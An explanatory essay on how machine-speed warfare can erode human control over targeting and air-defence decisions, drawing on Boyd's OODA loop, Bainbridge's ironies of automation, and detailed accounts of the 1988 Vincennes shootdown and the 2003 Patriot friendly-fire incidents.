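# How machine-speed warfare can sideline human decision-makers

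## The argument that speed sidelines people

Machine-speed warfare is fighting in which computers detect, decide or act faster than a person can follow. Its systems range from naval guns that can fire by themselves to programs that sort intelligence and suggest what to bomb. Engineers studied how automation affects human operators long before artificial intelligence (AI) reached the battlefield, and the question has since become political. In September 2026, critics warned a hearing in Washington that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

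Tempo is the rate at which a force must observe, decide and act to keep up with events or an opponent. Much of the debate concerns tempo in the targeting cycle, which soldiers often call the kill chain. The cycle runs from finding a target through approval and attack to assessing the result. A decision-support system speeds it up by sorting information or recommending targets or plans, but a person still makes the formal decision.

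Writers on autonomous weapons classify systems by the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person can stop an action already under way. The American Security Project's *Hyperwar* gives the example of the Phalanx, a ship's gun that in autonomous mode selects targets by radar, assesses the threat and fires. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the action once the system is running.

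### Five claims

People who worry about speed tend to present it as a single argument that weapons are getting faster, so machines must decide, so people lose control. The argument contains five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tempo rises | Intervals between warning and impact, or between finding a target and losing it, that shrink over the years | Intervals that hold steady, or haste that a force chose and could have avoided |
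| People delegate to keep up | Forces that hand decisions to software, or cut review time, as speed or volume grows | Forces that add staff or slow down instead, or that automate for other reasons, such as a shortage of soldiers |
| Those left supervising lose attention and skill | Experiments in which supervisors miss more faults, or take over less well, than people doing the task by hand | Supervisors who catch failures as well as manual operators do, or who stay sharp through practice |
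| Decisions get worse | More errors from machine and supervisor together than from people alone, on comparable cases | As few errors, or fewer |
| Responsibility blurs | Inquiries or courts that establish a harm and can fairly hold nobody to account for it | Inquiries that trace the decision to particular people and hold them to it |

The hardest of these questions to settle is whether decisions get worse. An accident with an automated weapon proves little by itself, because people acting alone also fire at the wrong things. Settling the question would require comparing how often such mistakes happen with and without automation, and wars seldom allow that comparison. Even if decisions improved, it could become less clear who is responsible for them. A system that makes fewer mistakes than a human crew will still sometimes kill the wrong people, and someone will still have to answer for those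 deaths.

### Boyd's loop and hyperwar

The belief that the faster side wins owes much to John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a posthumous edition of his 1987 briefing slides, describes a cycle of four steps. A combatant observes what is happening, orients (makes sense of it using experience and expectations), decides, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. Soldiers call it the OODA loop, after the initials of the steps.

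Boyd started from dogfights, where he wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy more quickly than its opponent while turning inside it. He generalised this into the principle that winning requires operating "at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries", or getting inside their loop. This confuses the slower side, because the situation has changed by the time it has understood a move and answered it. Its picture of events is then out of date, and it over-reacts or under-reacts. Boyd advised compressing one's own time and also stretching out the adversary's, by obscuring what the adversary can see and hampering what they can do. Enthusiasts for automation tend to leave out the second part, which doesn't require a fast computer.

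In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition, took the idea to its limit in "On Hyperwar", an article in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings* (C4ISRNET, 2017). They defined hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the loop, so that each cycle takes almost no time. *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract from their later book, argues that people decide slowly, tire and need rest, while software decides quickly, does not tire and can be copied cheaply. Commanders would therefore set broad goals, and machines would make thousands of individual decisions without further input. In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain added that an enemy with a much slower loop would be unable to respond.

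This argument is a forecast, and one of the people making it ran a company that sold the technology. The most concrete contest Husain cites is a 2020 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which algorithms beat human F-16 pilots 5-1 in simulated dogfights. He concedes that people have questioned whether the rules were fair. Even taken at face value, the result comes from dogfighting, where Boyd started and where fractions of a second matter most. It doesn't show whether a force gains anything by choosing buildings to bomb at the same pace.

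A better argument for delegation rests on speed and holds even if machines don't decide well. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that software can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the decision cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. An opponent that removes the person can run its cycle orders of magnitude faster. A side that fears its opponent will delegate therefore has reason enough to do so first.

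The piece also cites the Zero Day Clock, a computer security industry tracker that follows the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. Tempo has plainly risen in this field, and defenders did not choose it. The measurement does not cover missiles and bombs, however, and the piece argues that people should keep making most military decisions.

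The argument depends heavily on who sets the pace. Commanders cannot extend the time they have to respond to an incoming missile, so delegating the decision to a machine may be the only way to respond at all. But a headquarters that wants to strike hundreds of fixed buildings in a day has chosen that pace itself, and delegation is one option among several.

### Losing authority and keeping it in name

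People can lose control of a decision in two ways. A military can remove the approval step, in which case everyone involved knows that the machine now decides, and lawmakers can debate the change. Or it can keep the step while the reviewer lacks the time, the information or the practical freedom to refuse. The formal procedure then stays the same, because the reviewer still gives approval.

Many recent writers worry more about the quieter route, in which people keep their formal role but lose real control over decisions. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an essay on Ukraine, raises the question of what happens to the safeguard of human review when there are too many targets for any operator to check. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Annett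 and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe a gradual change. At first, software only gathers data and makes recommendations. Then it ranks and filters what people see, and the decision-maker becomes a supervisor who keeps the authority to decide but has less and less time to reflect.

People can also lose control of a decision well before anyone approves it. An article published by E-International Relations (2022) treats a decision as the output of a process. US Army and Marine Corps planners mark "decision points" in advance, when the commander will choose among courses of action that the staff has already listed. If software has filtered the reports and drafted the list, the commander can choose only from what the software left in.

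Critics of autonomous weapons therefore ask for meaningful human control, a contested standard under which people must have enough information, time and power to determine how force is used. US policy calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgment, which can vary by weapon. Neither standard specifies how long a review must take. To judge whether human approval is more than a formality, an outsider has to look at how long each approval took, what evidence the reviewer could open, how often reviewers refused and whether a refusal stopped the attack. A reviewer who never refuses anything from a system known to make mistakes provides little oversight.

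### Bainbridge's ironies

The claim about attention and skill is older than military AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. She started from the observation that designers see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, yet leave him every task they could not automate. Automating the easy parts of the job leaves the operator with the hardest parts and without the daily practice that would have prepared him for them.

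She described how automation erodes operators' skill and their awareness of the process. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. Manual skill decays without use, which researchers call skill fade, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when the automation fails and the plant is behaving strangely. Operators also lose track of the current situation. Those working by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over in seconds has no such picture. The slower and poorer response that results is called the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

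Watching is difficult. Bainbridge cited research from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The decline in detection of rare events as time spent watching increases is called the vigilance decrement. A supervisor also cannot check a computer's work as it goes along if the computer was installed because it weighs more factors more quickly than a person can. The supervisor can only judge whether the output looks acceptable, and Bainbridge called that task impossible when human judgment had already been found inadequate.

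She also noticed that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had learned the work by hand, as the next generation would not. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, similarly argue that a commander's intuition grows through practice and that reliance on AI wears it away. They base their argument on the theory of Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian writer on war, and it would need evidence from officers' careers to support it.

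Supervisors can show automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what it does not flag. They can also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment that looked for both in West Point cadets and the general public.

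Bainbridge's paper is a short review of other people's studies, and the operators it describes suffer mostly from having too little to do. That description fits an air-defence crew on a quiet night better than an analyst overloaded by a queue of recommended targets. Both may approve a bad decision, but experiments on bored operators do not show what happens to overloaded ones.

### Ten reviewers and a thousand targets

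Simple arithmetic shows how overload arises. The following example is invented. A headquarters has ten reviewers, each working one 12-hour shift a day, and its software recommends 1,000 targets a day. The time available for each target is

reviewers × minutes per shift ÷ targets = 10 × 720 ÷ 1,000 = 7.2 minutes.

Suppose a proper review takes 30 minutes, which covers looking at the imagery, checking how old the intelligence is and asking who else is in the building. A thousand reviews a day then take 30,000 minutes. A reviewer on a twelve-hour shift has 720 minutes, so the headquarters needs at least 42 reviewers. Even with 42, each has less than six minutes per shift left for meals, handovers and difficult cases.

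With only ten reviewers, the commander has four choices:

- More staff: find another 32 qualified people.
- Fewer targets: cut the list to the 240 a day that ten people can review properly.
- Thinner review: give each target 7.2 minutes, about a quarter of what it needs.
- Delegation: review 240 and let the software decide the other 760.

The commander could combine these options. Twenty reviewers, for example, could properly handle 480 targets a day. But ten people cannot fully review a thousand targets a day, and if the commander chooses none of the options, the backlog grows by 760 targets every day.

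Speed can mean high volume or short deadlines, and adding staff solves only the problem of volume. Forty-two people working in parallel can review a thousand targets a day, but each target still waits at least half an hour. If the targets are trucks that will move in ten minutes, the headquarters must let some go, review them less carefully or delegate.

*Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, published in December 2024 in the US Army War College's journal War Room, considers what happens when nobody makes the choice openly. The title comes from a television comedy in which two women wrapping sweets on an accelerating conveyor belt hide some in their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped sweets and orders the belt to go faster. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the college who wrote the paper, expect officers at the approval points of an AI-driven kill chain to behave similarly. Asking for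 help fails when everyone is overloaded, and giving up goes against military culture, so people improvise.

They describe three ways reviewers can improvise under pressure. Reviewers can bundle many recommendations into one approval, so they no longer know what each contains. They are still officially in the loop, but in practice they are only on the loop. They can also defer to the software, accepting its proposals without the required checks. Finally, they can change the settings without permission, for instance by switching from detailed reports to summaries or by letting the software handle more cases alone. Each improvisation relieves the immediate pressure, but the loss of scrutiny goes unnoticed until something goes wrong.

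In a fast and closely connected system, a mistake can also spread before anyone has time to catch it. Annett and Giordano add that the mistake might never be discovered if commanders judge the result of a strike through the same data systems that recommended it, because the error that led to the strike can also make it look successful.

The War College essay's evidence is limited to a comedy sketch, psychological theory and two quotations from Israeli officers about a targeting system used in Gaza. Its predictions concern a kind of war that had not yet happened, but they are specific enough to test. Review times should fall as queues lengthen, approvals should come in batches, and settings should drift toward more automation. Hill and Gerras think lethal systems that decide without people are probably inevitable, and they do not ask for stronger human control. They expect a human approver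 in high-intensity war to slow the system down and make its decisions worse.

Bundled and deferred approvals also make it harder to tell who decided. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for subordinates' crimes that he or she knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine was designed for human subordinates, and software cannot commit a crime. Annett and Giordano argue that as autonomy grows, human influence shifts to the people who design, program and authorise a system, so authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators. Some philosophers and lawyers go further and claim that for some harms caused by autonomous systems, nobody can fairly be held responsible, which they call a responsibility gap. Kahn is not persuaded, because militaries already have rules for assigning responsibility when a ship runs aground or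 a plane crashes, and she expects them to write rules for autonomous systems too.

### Where speed does not decide, and where delegation helps

If the faster side does not reliably win, much of the pressure to delegate decisions to machines goes away. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated military centre for air power, argues that quicker decisions are not necessarily better. A force that rushes through its own loop can lose track of what the enemy is doing, when it would have done better to wait for the moment of greatest advantage. The paper also questions whether the loop describes strategy at all, as opposed to single engagements.

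Boyd's admirers tend to agree. *Speed versus Quickness*, a post on Slightly East of New, a blog devoted to his ideas, describes two hypothetical opponents, A and B. B goes through the decision loop faster but has misread the situation, so every quick move takes B further into A's plan, and A holds the initiative despite being slower. Boyd's editor, Grant Hammond, likewise says that what Boyd meant by rapidity includes knowing when to slow down.

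Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, bases a full defence of human commanders on this reading of Boyd. He argues that orientation gives observations their meaning and draws on experience, culture and a feel for the unexpected that machines lack. The claim about machines dates from 2022 and needs retesting on current systems. His reading of Boyd, that speed helps a side that has understood its situation but hurries a confused one into mistakes, does not depend on that claim. Johnson also reports a more basic criticism, that the OODA loop is too loosely defined to test and has little empirical support. If so, the loop is a weak foundation for hyperwar as well as for his own case.

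All of this applies most to planning and targeting, where there is often time to wait, and applies little to a crew when a missile is already in the air.

The other objection is that handing over a decision may improve it. Kahn gives the example of the F/A-18 jet. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the correct angle, and a pilot who tries to help makes a crash more likely. The flight manual tells pilots to "remain out of the loop" and watch, though they stay responsible for the aircraft throughout. Bainbridge, whom critics of automation like to quote, likewise wrote that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant.

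*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, extends this argument to combat. Because direct human control cancels the speed that makes the robots worth having, the paper proposes that humans command them instead, giving them authority to carry out decisions locally. Armies have long given junior officers this kind of authority, but a junior officer, unlike a robot, can question an order and stand trial afterwards.

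The catapult example applies to some decisions better than others. Engineers can work out beforehand how a launch should go and test it repeatedly, and everyone on deck can see at once whether it worked. But they can't work out beforehand whether a particular man on a roof is a fighter or someone repairing a water tank, and if the machine misidentifies him, the people who approved the strike may never find out.

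## Air defence: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

In air defence, the attacker determines how quickly defenders must act. Armed forces handed parts of the work to computers decades ago, and two of the disasters that followed are unusually well documented. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one.

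### How much time a crew has

The upper limit is distance divided by speed. If radar first picks up a missile 30 km away, the missile arrives after 100 seconds at 0.3 km/s, a little below the speed of sound, and after 30 seconds at 1 km/s. A crew can't spend all of that deciding. The radar needs time to form a track, the interceptor needs time to fly out, and the two missiles should meet some way short of whatever the crew is defending. What remains is

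decision time = (detection range − intercept range) ÷ missile speed − interceptor flight time − tracking time.

Suppose the interception must happen 5 km out, the interceptor takes 5 seconds to get there and the radar needs 10 seconds to form a track. The crew then has 25 ÷ 0.3 − 15, or about 68 seconds, to decide what to do about the slower missile, and 25 ÷ 1 − 15, or 10 seconds, for the faster one. The faster missile travels a little over three times as fast but leaves the crew only about one-seventh of the time to think, because the 15-second delay is the same in both cases.

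An alternative to delegating the decision is to detect threats from further away. With radar that reaches 60 km, the crew facing the faster missile has 40 seconds instead of 10. In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the long-range radar of Aegis, the Vincennes's combat system, gives operators more time to gather data and think. He added that a ship loses much of this benefit when it is close to an airfield on land, as the Vincennes was, because an aircraft is already near when it first appears.

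### Who fires

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two firing modes. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes them in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects, but an operator must authorise firing. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop. In either mode, the operator can still abort a missile in flight, and launchers set to standby cannot fire.

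A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to counter the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where it was reasonable to let a computer run the battle. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many friendly jets and ambiguous tracks. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle" there, meaning that they handle unusual cases badly. He also criticises the mode for being all or nothing, because operators have few chances to influence an engagement once the mode is on.

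When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles came in too fast for people to work through each step. Critics have since disputed how many Scuds Patriot hit, but the Army was pleased with its performance at the time and continued to rely on the mode.

Aegis combines a ship's radar, computers and weapon controls. The Pentagon's released version of the Vincennes investigation leaves the section on combat-systems doctrine blank, but the timeline shows that the crew made the decision to fire and ran the engagement by hand. Operators assigned identities to radar contacts, a supervisor pressed a button marked "firing authorize", and the captain turned a key. The ship also carried two Phalanx guns, which can fire by themselves. One was broken, and the crew had set the other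 to automatic but under a "hold fire" order.

### Iran Air 655, minute by minute

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes and a frigate, the Elmer Montgomery, were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the Stark, the year before, and commanders had warned of a possible Iranian attack around the American holiday on 4 July. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with civilian airlines. Iran Air's regular flight to Dubai left Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable aboard the Vincennes.

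Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, had both the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The table compares the two. Distances are in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km).

| Time (UTC) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New contact at 47 miles, transmitting code 6760 in a mode that civilian aircraft use | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
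| 06:48–06:49 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet and climbing | The crew challenges an Iranian patrol plane, which answers, and then sends the airliner a first warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14, and a colleague puts that label on the large display |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare officer reports an F-14 to the task-force commander and proposes to fire at 20 miles. Another officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
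| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire at the 20-mile mark, and warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | An operator starts to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles and 12,950 feet at launch, 8 miles and 13,500 feet at impact | The captain turns the firing key. Several operators later recall an altitude near 7,800 feet |

The two missiles killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner had climbed steadily inside its assigned corridor from take-off until they hit it.

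The F-14 label came from a single stray signal. Aircraft carry a transponder that answers electronic challenges with a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Military aircraft use Mode II for these replies, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. The supervisor's handset picked up replies from a distance that he had to set by hand. He selected the airliner as it took off and kept the handset set to the airport's distance for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. Layers of air over the sea were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply he saw, a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The ship's main computer, which matches each code to a track, never attached a military code to the airliner.

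The altitude error is harder to explain. The sailor who called out the descent had a readout showing that the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty thought the sailor might have misread range as altitude, or might have called out ranges that others took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. By then the sailor was shouting updates in every gap on a crowded voice circuit, because he feared that the gun battle was distracting his superiors from the aircraft.

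The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have verified the report by glancing at his console, but he passed it on without checking. He testified that numbers meant nothing to him at that point "because I reacted to people", and he had worked with these people and trusted them. The equipment made checking less likely, because the large screens that the senior officers shared could not show altitude as it changed. He was also handling radio reports to the task force. After one of the ship's guns jammed, the ship turned sharply to bring another to bear, which threw books and loose gear across the room.

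Captain Will Rogers made the decision. He had known of the aircraft for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and spent most of that time watching the gunboats. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers had also asked the task-force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, for approval, and Less agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. Less was a second person in the loop, but he was in Bahrain without a usable live data link, so he had only the information the Vincennes gave him.

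The reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. Crist thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any single mistake decided the outcome. He argued that even without the F-14 report, the contact would have been labelled "unidentified assumed hostile" and would have been closing on the ship without answering.

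Crowe may be right about that, but then the problem becomes how the aircraft was labelled. If an aircraft counts as hostile until proven otherwise, and nothing can prove otherwise in time, the labelling rule largely determines the decision. The crew's recent experience also favoured treating aircraft as hostile. In the month to 2 July, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, although more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the region every week. Sailors who remember mainly the aircraft they challenged will think airliners are much rarer than they are.

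The captain of another American ship, the frigate Sides, was about 18 miles away and judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. He noted that it was not going to pass close to him, that it gave off no fighter radar signals and that F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Two of his crew thought it was a regular airline flight. His judgement was somewhat easier to make, since the plane was not flying towards his ship and no gunboats were attacking it. Still, it was possible to judge the aircraft harmless within the same few minutes.

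### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Later writers have recast the case as one of people overruling a correct machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner but the crew rejected its output, and uses this as an example of algorithm aversion.

The investigation found that people had typed in the only identities Aegis held for the airliner, first "assumed enemy" and then F-14. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The system held a steadily rising altitude and a Mode III code, which were both consistent with an airliner. Neither was proof, because Iranian military aircraft had also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial routes.

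The crew therefore had accurate measurements, but several of them misread the data or did not look at it. Putting altitude on the screen that the captain was watching might have helped. Telling the crew to trust the computer's advice would not have, because the computer had given no advice for them to reject.

The tapes also showed that the first public account was wrong. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Crowe first announced that the plane was diving, flying faster than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted him on all three points. However, technicians could not recover what the captain and his two senior advisers had called up on their own displays, so nobody can establish which figures they looked at before the launch.

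### Patriot's three incidents in Iraq

According to The Register (2004), at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's operators had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

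Patriot's computer classifies an object partly by how it flies. Its programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types in use worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began descending towards the runway. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin, in a statement recorded in Hansard (2004), said the battery's misidentification was the immediate cause but stressed that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's IFF had also failed. FlightGlobal reported that investigators suspected a power fault and that the equipment had seemed to the aircrew to be working normally.

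The battery also lacked vital parts of its communications equipment, which were still on their way to the Gulf, and its operators were newly trained, FlightGlobal reported. British accounts call the battery "autonomous" because it was cut off from the headquarters and other radars that might have recognised the Tornado. The word has caused confusion, but it does not indicate whether the battery was set to fire automatically. Public accounts are hard to reconcile on that point. The British inquiry described the crew as launching the missile, while Hawley treats automatic mode as the Army's normal practice at the time.

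The inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. It also judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting could have been fatal if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile. But the crew faced this time pressure only because the system had wrongly classified the aircraft as a missile, so the error itself reduced the time they had to discover it.

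After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. The next shooting happened with this safeguard in place. Electromagnetic interference created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that his batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher with a valid target fires at once.

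The Patriot missile flew towards a ballistic missile that did not exist. Its seeker then searched the area and found a US Navy F-18 whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. He died instantly. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had shot at an aircraft. A person had completed the human approval step, but the step failed because the same order had a different effect in automatic mode than in semi-automatic mode.

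Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that in the third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response. The battery did not launch a missile. A misidentification can therefore start a fight between friendly forces even if the battery's crew never fires, since a pilot has to react to being tracked.

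Patriot units also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion. Hawley counts eleven engagements in all, so the other two hit friendly aircraft. This is a small sample, and nobody can say how a battery firing only by hand would have done. It might have spared the aircraft but missed some of the missiles.

### Crews who had learned to trust

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, set up a task force to examine Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, the task force concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that soldiers should have played a greater part in choosing targets. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed poorly, and the Army could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Crews had followed a largely automatic procedure and had learned to trust the software. That approach suits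 defence against a barrage of missiles, but in Iraq there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy weapons in the sky. The task force called the underlying fault "not exactly a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, and could not understand why the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.

Hawley places much of the blame on decisions the Army took after 1991. The Army had concluded that automatic mode worked, so it staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. The remaining training consisted largely of rote drills that soldiers performed to qualify for duty. They learned the procedure for an engagement but got little practice with ambiguous cases or with finding out why the system had classified a track as it did. In Hawley's view, such a crew leaves the Army with a "de facto fully automated system", even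 with people at the controls.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley found that Patriot crews had the same trouble staying alert and keeping track of events that Bainbridge had described in control rooms. He came to believe that no one could reasonably be expected to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably.

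That is hard to reconcile with his call for better training. If nobody can do the job reliably, longer courses will not make it safe. Hawley partly admits this when he writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for such work. His position makes most sense as two separate claims, that expertise helps a crew judge whether a track looks wrong once they are paying attention to it, and that it does little to keep them attentive through an uneventful night.

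Hawley is not a neutral witness. He says that he warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, and that a technical specialist on its investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The paper was not published until 2005. However, the Defense Science Board's conclusions about automation and trust agree with his. Hawley also does not oppose automatic fire in all cases. He argues that operators who insist on approving each shot could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and that trusting the machine too little would then be the dangerous error.

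### Misreading good data and believing bad data

The lessons of the two cases seem to be opposite. Crew members on the Vincennes misreported what their instruments correctly showed, and relying more on the data might have saved the Iranian airliner. In Iraq, the Patriot crews trusted the computer too much when it was wrong, which helped to kill the crew of the Tornado.

One way to reconcile the two cases is to separate measurements from conclusions. Aegis had measured the airliner's altitude, whereas Patriot had concluded that the Tornado was a missile from measurements of how it was flying. A crew has good reason to trust a radar altitude more than a label that a computer has inferred from broad criteria. This rule fails for the F-18, because interference had corrupted the measurement itself. Checking the label more carefully would not have helped, since there was no real object behind the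 track.

The crews' workloads also differed. The Vincennes's control room crew were overloaded, and several of their mistakes came from dividing their attention between a gun battle and an aircraft, while Patriot operators had long stretches with almost nothing to do. Human control did not save the airliner, so returning Patriot to semi-automatic mode would not by itself have protected the Tornado. An operator who trusts the threat classification and expects to be killed within a minute unless they fire will probably authorise the shot.

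In both cases, the aircraft's failure to reply counted against it. The airliner did not reply to radio warnings, and the Tornado did not answer an electronic challenge. Fogarty thought the Iranian pilot was probably not monitoring the international distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and with two air-traffic controllers. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing. The Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder was not responding. People under time pressure treated the lack of a reply as evidence of hostility, although a fault or a busy pilot could explain it equally well.

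### What the Navy and the Army changed

After the Vincennes inquiry, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved most of Fogarty's recommendations and sent them to the Navy for action. To address specific errors, the Navy was to reconsider the design of the large screens so they could show altitude, and to look for a way to make the IFF handset follow a selected aircraft automatically. Crowe wanted the display to show whether a contact was climbing or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest. Fogarty also asked for training in crowded airspace, including exercises with target drones imitating airliners, and for research into how combat stress affects crews. On the Vincennes itself, the air-warfare officer was to stop doubling as a radio operator.

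The Army's response to the Patriot shootings began with a restriction imposed by the Air Force, which controls the Army's long-range missile units. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred these units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but sacrificed the speed for which the Army had adopted automatic mode. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request permission, so Hawley judged that the rule removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, which he attributes to luck. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

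The Army later made more lasting changes. It added oversight to Patriot's chain of engagement decisions and officially accepted that the system can be wrong. Trainees now work through incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classifications. The Army was also developing a new IFF interrogator for its air-defence weapons and planned to test it on Patriot in 2006, according to *Mark XIIA IFF*, a Pentagon report on the programme.

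Hawley found that the Army did not lengthen its courses much, and that its personnel system still moved operators to other jobs before they became expert. In later tests of Patriot's software, crews kept making the kind of mistakes that had killed the three airmen, especially when a test departed from its script and they faced something they had never practised.

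## What automation does to attention, skill and trust

Hawley's findings about Patriot crews come from one person's close observation of one weapon. In a laboratory, researchers can make a machine fail repeatedly and count how often the person supervising it notices. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who watch screens, but their subjects have seldom been soldiers.

### Watching for rare events

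During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay by radar for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more often they missed a submarine's blip on the screen. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He sat people in front of a simulated radar display, known as the Clock Test, and counted the signals they caught over two hours. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review written with tank crews in mind, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session.

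Many later experiments found the same vigilance decrement. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. On very demanding tasks it can begin within the first few minutes. Bainbridge's half-hour is about when the decline levels off, but a drop of 10 percent is far too small to support her claim that nobody can watch effectively for longer.

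A watcher can miss a signal because he can no longer tell it from the background, or because he now wants more evidence before he reports anything. To separate the two, researchers count false alarms as well as correct detections, or hits. Signal detection theory combines them into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

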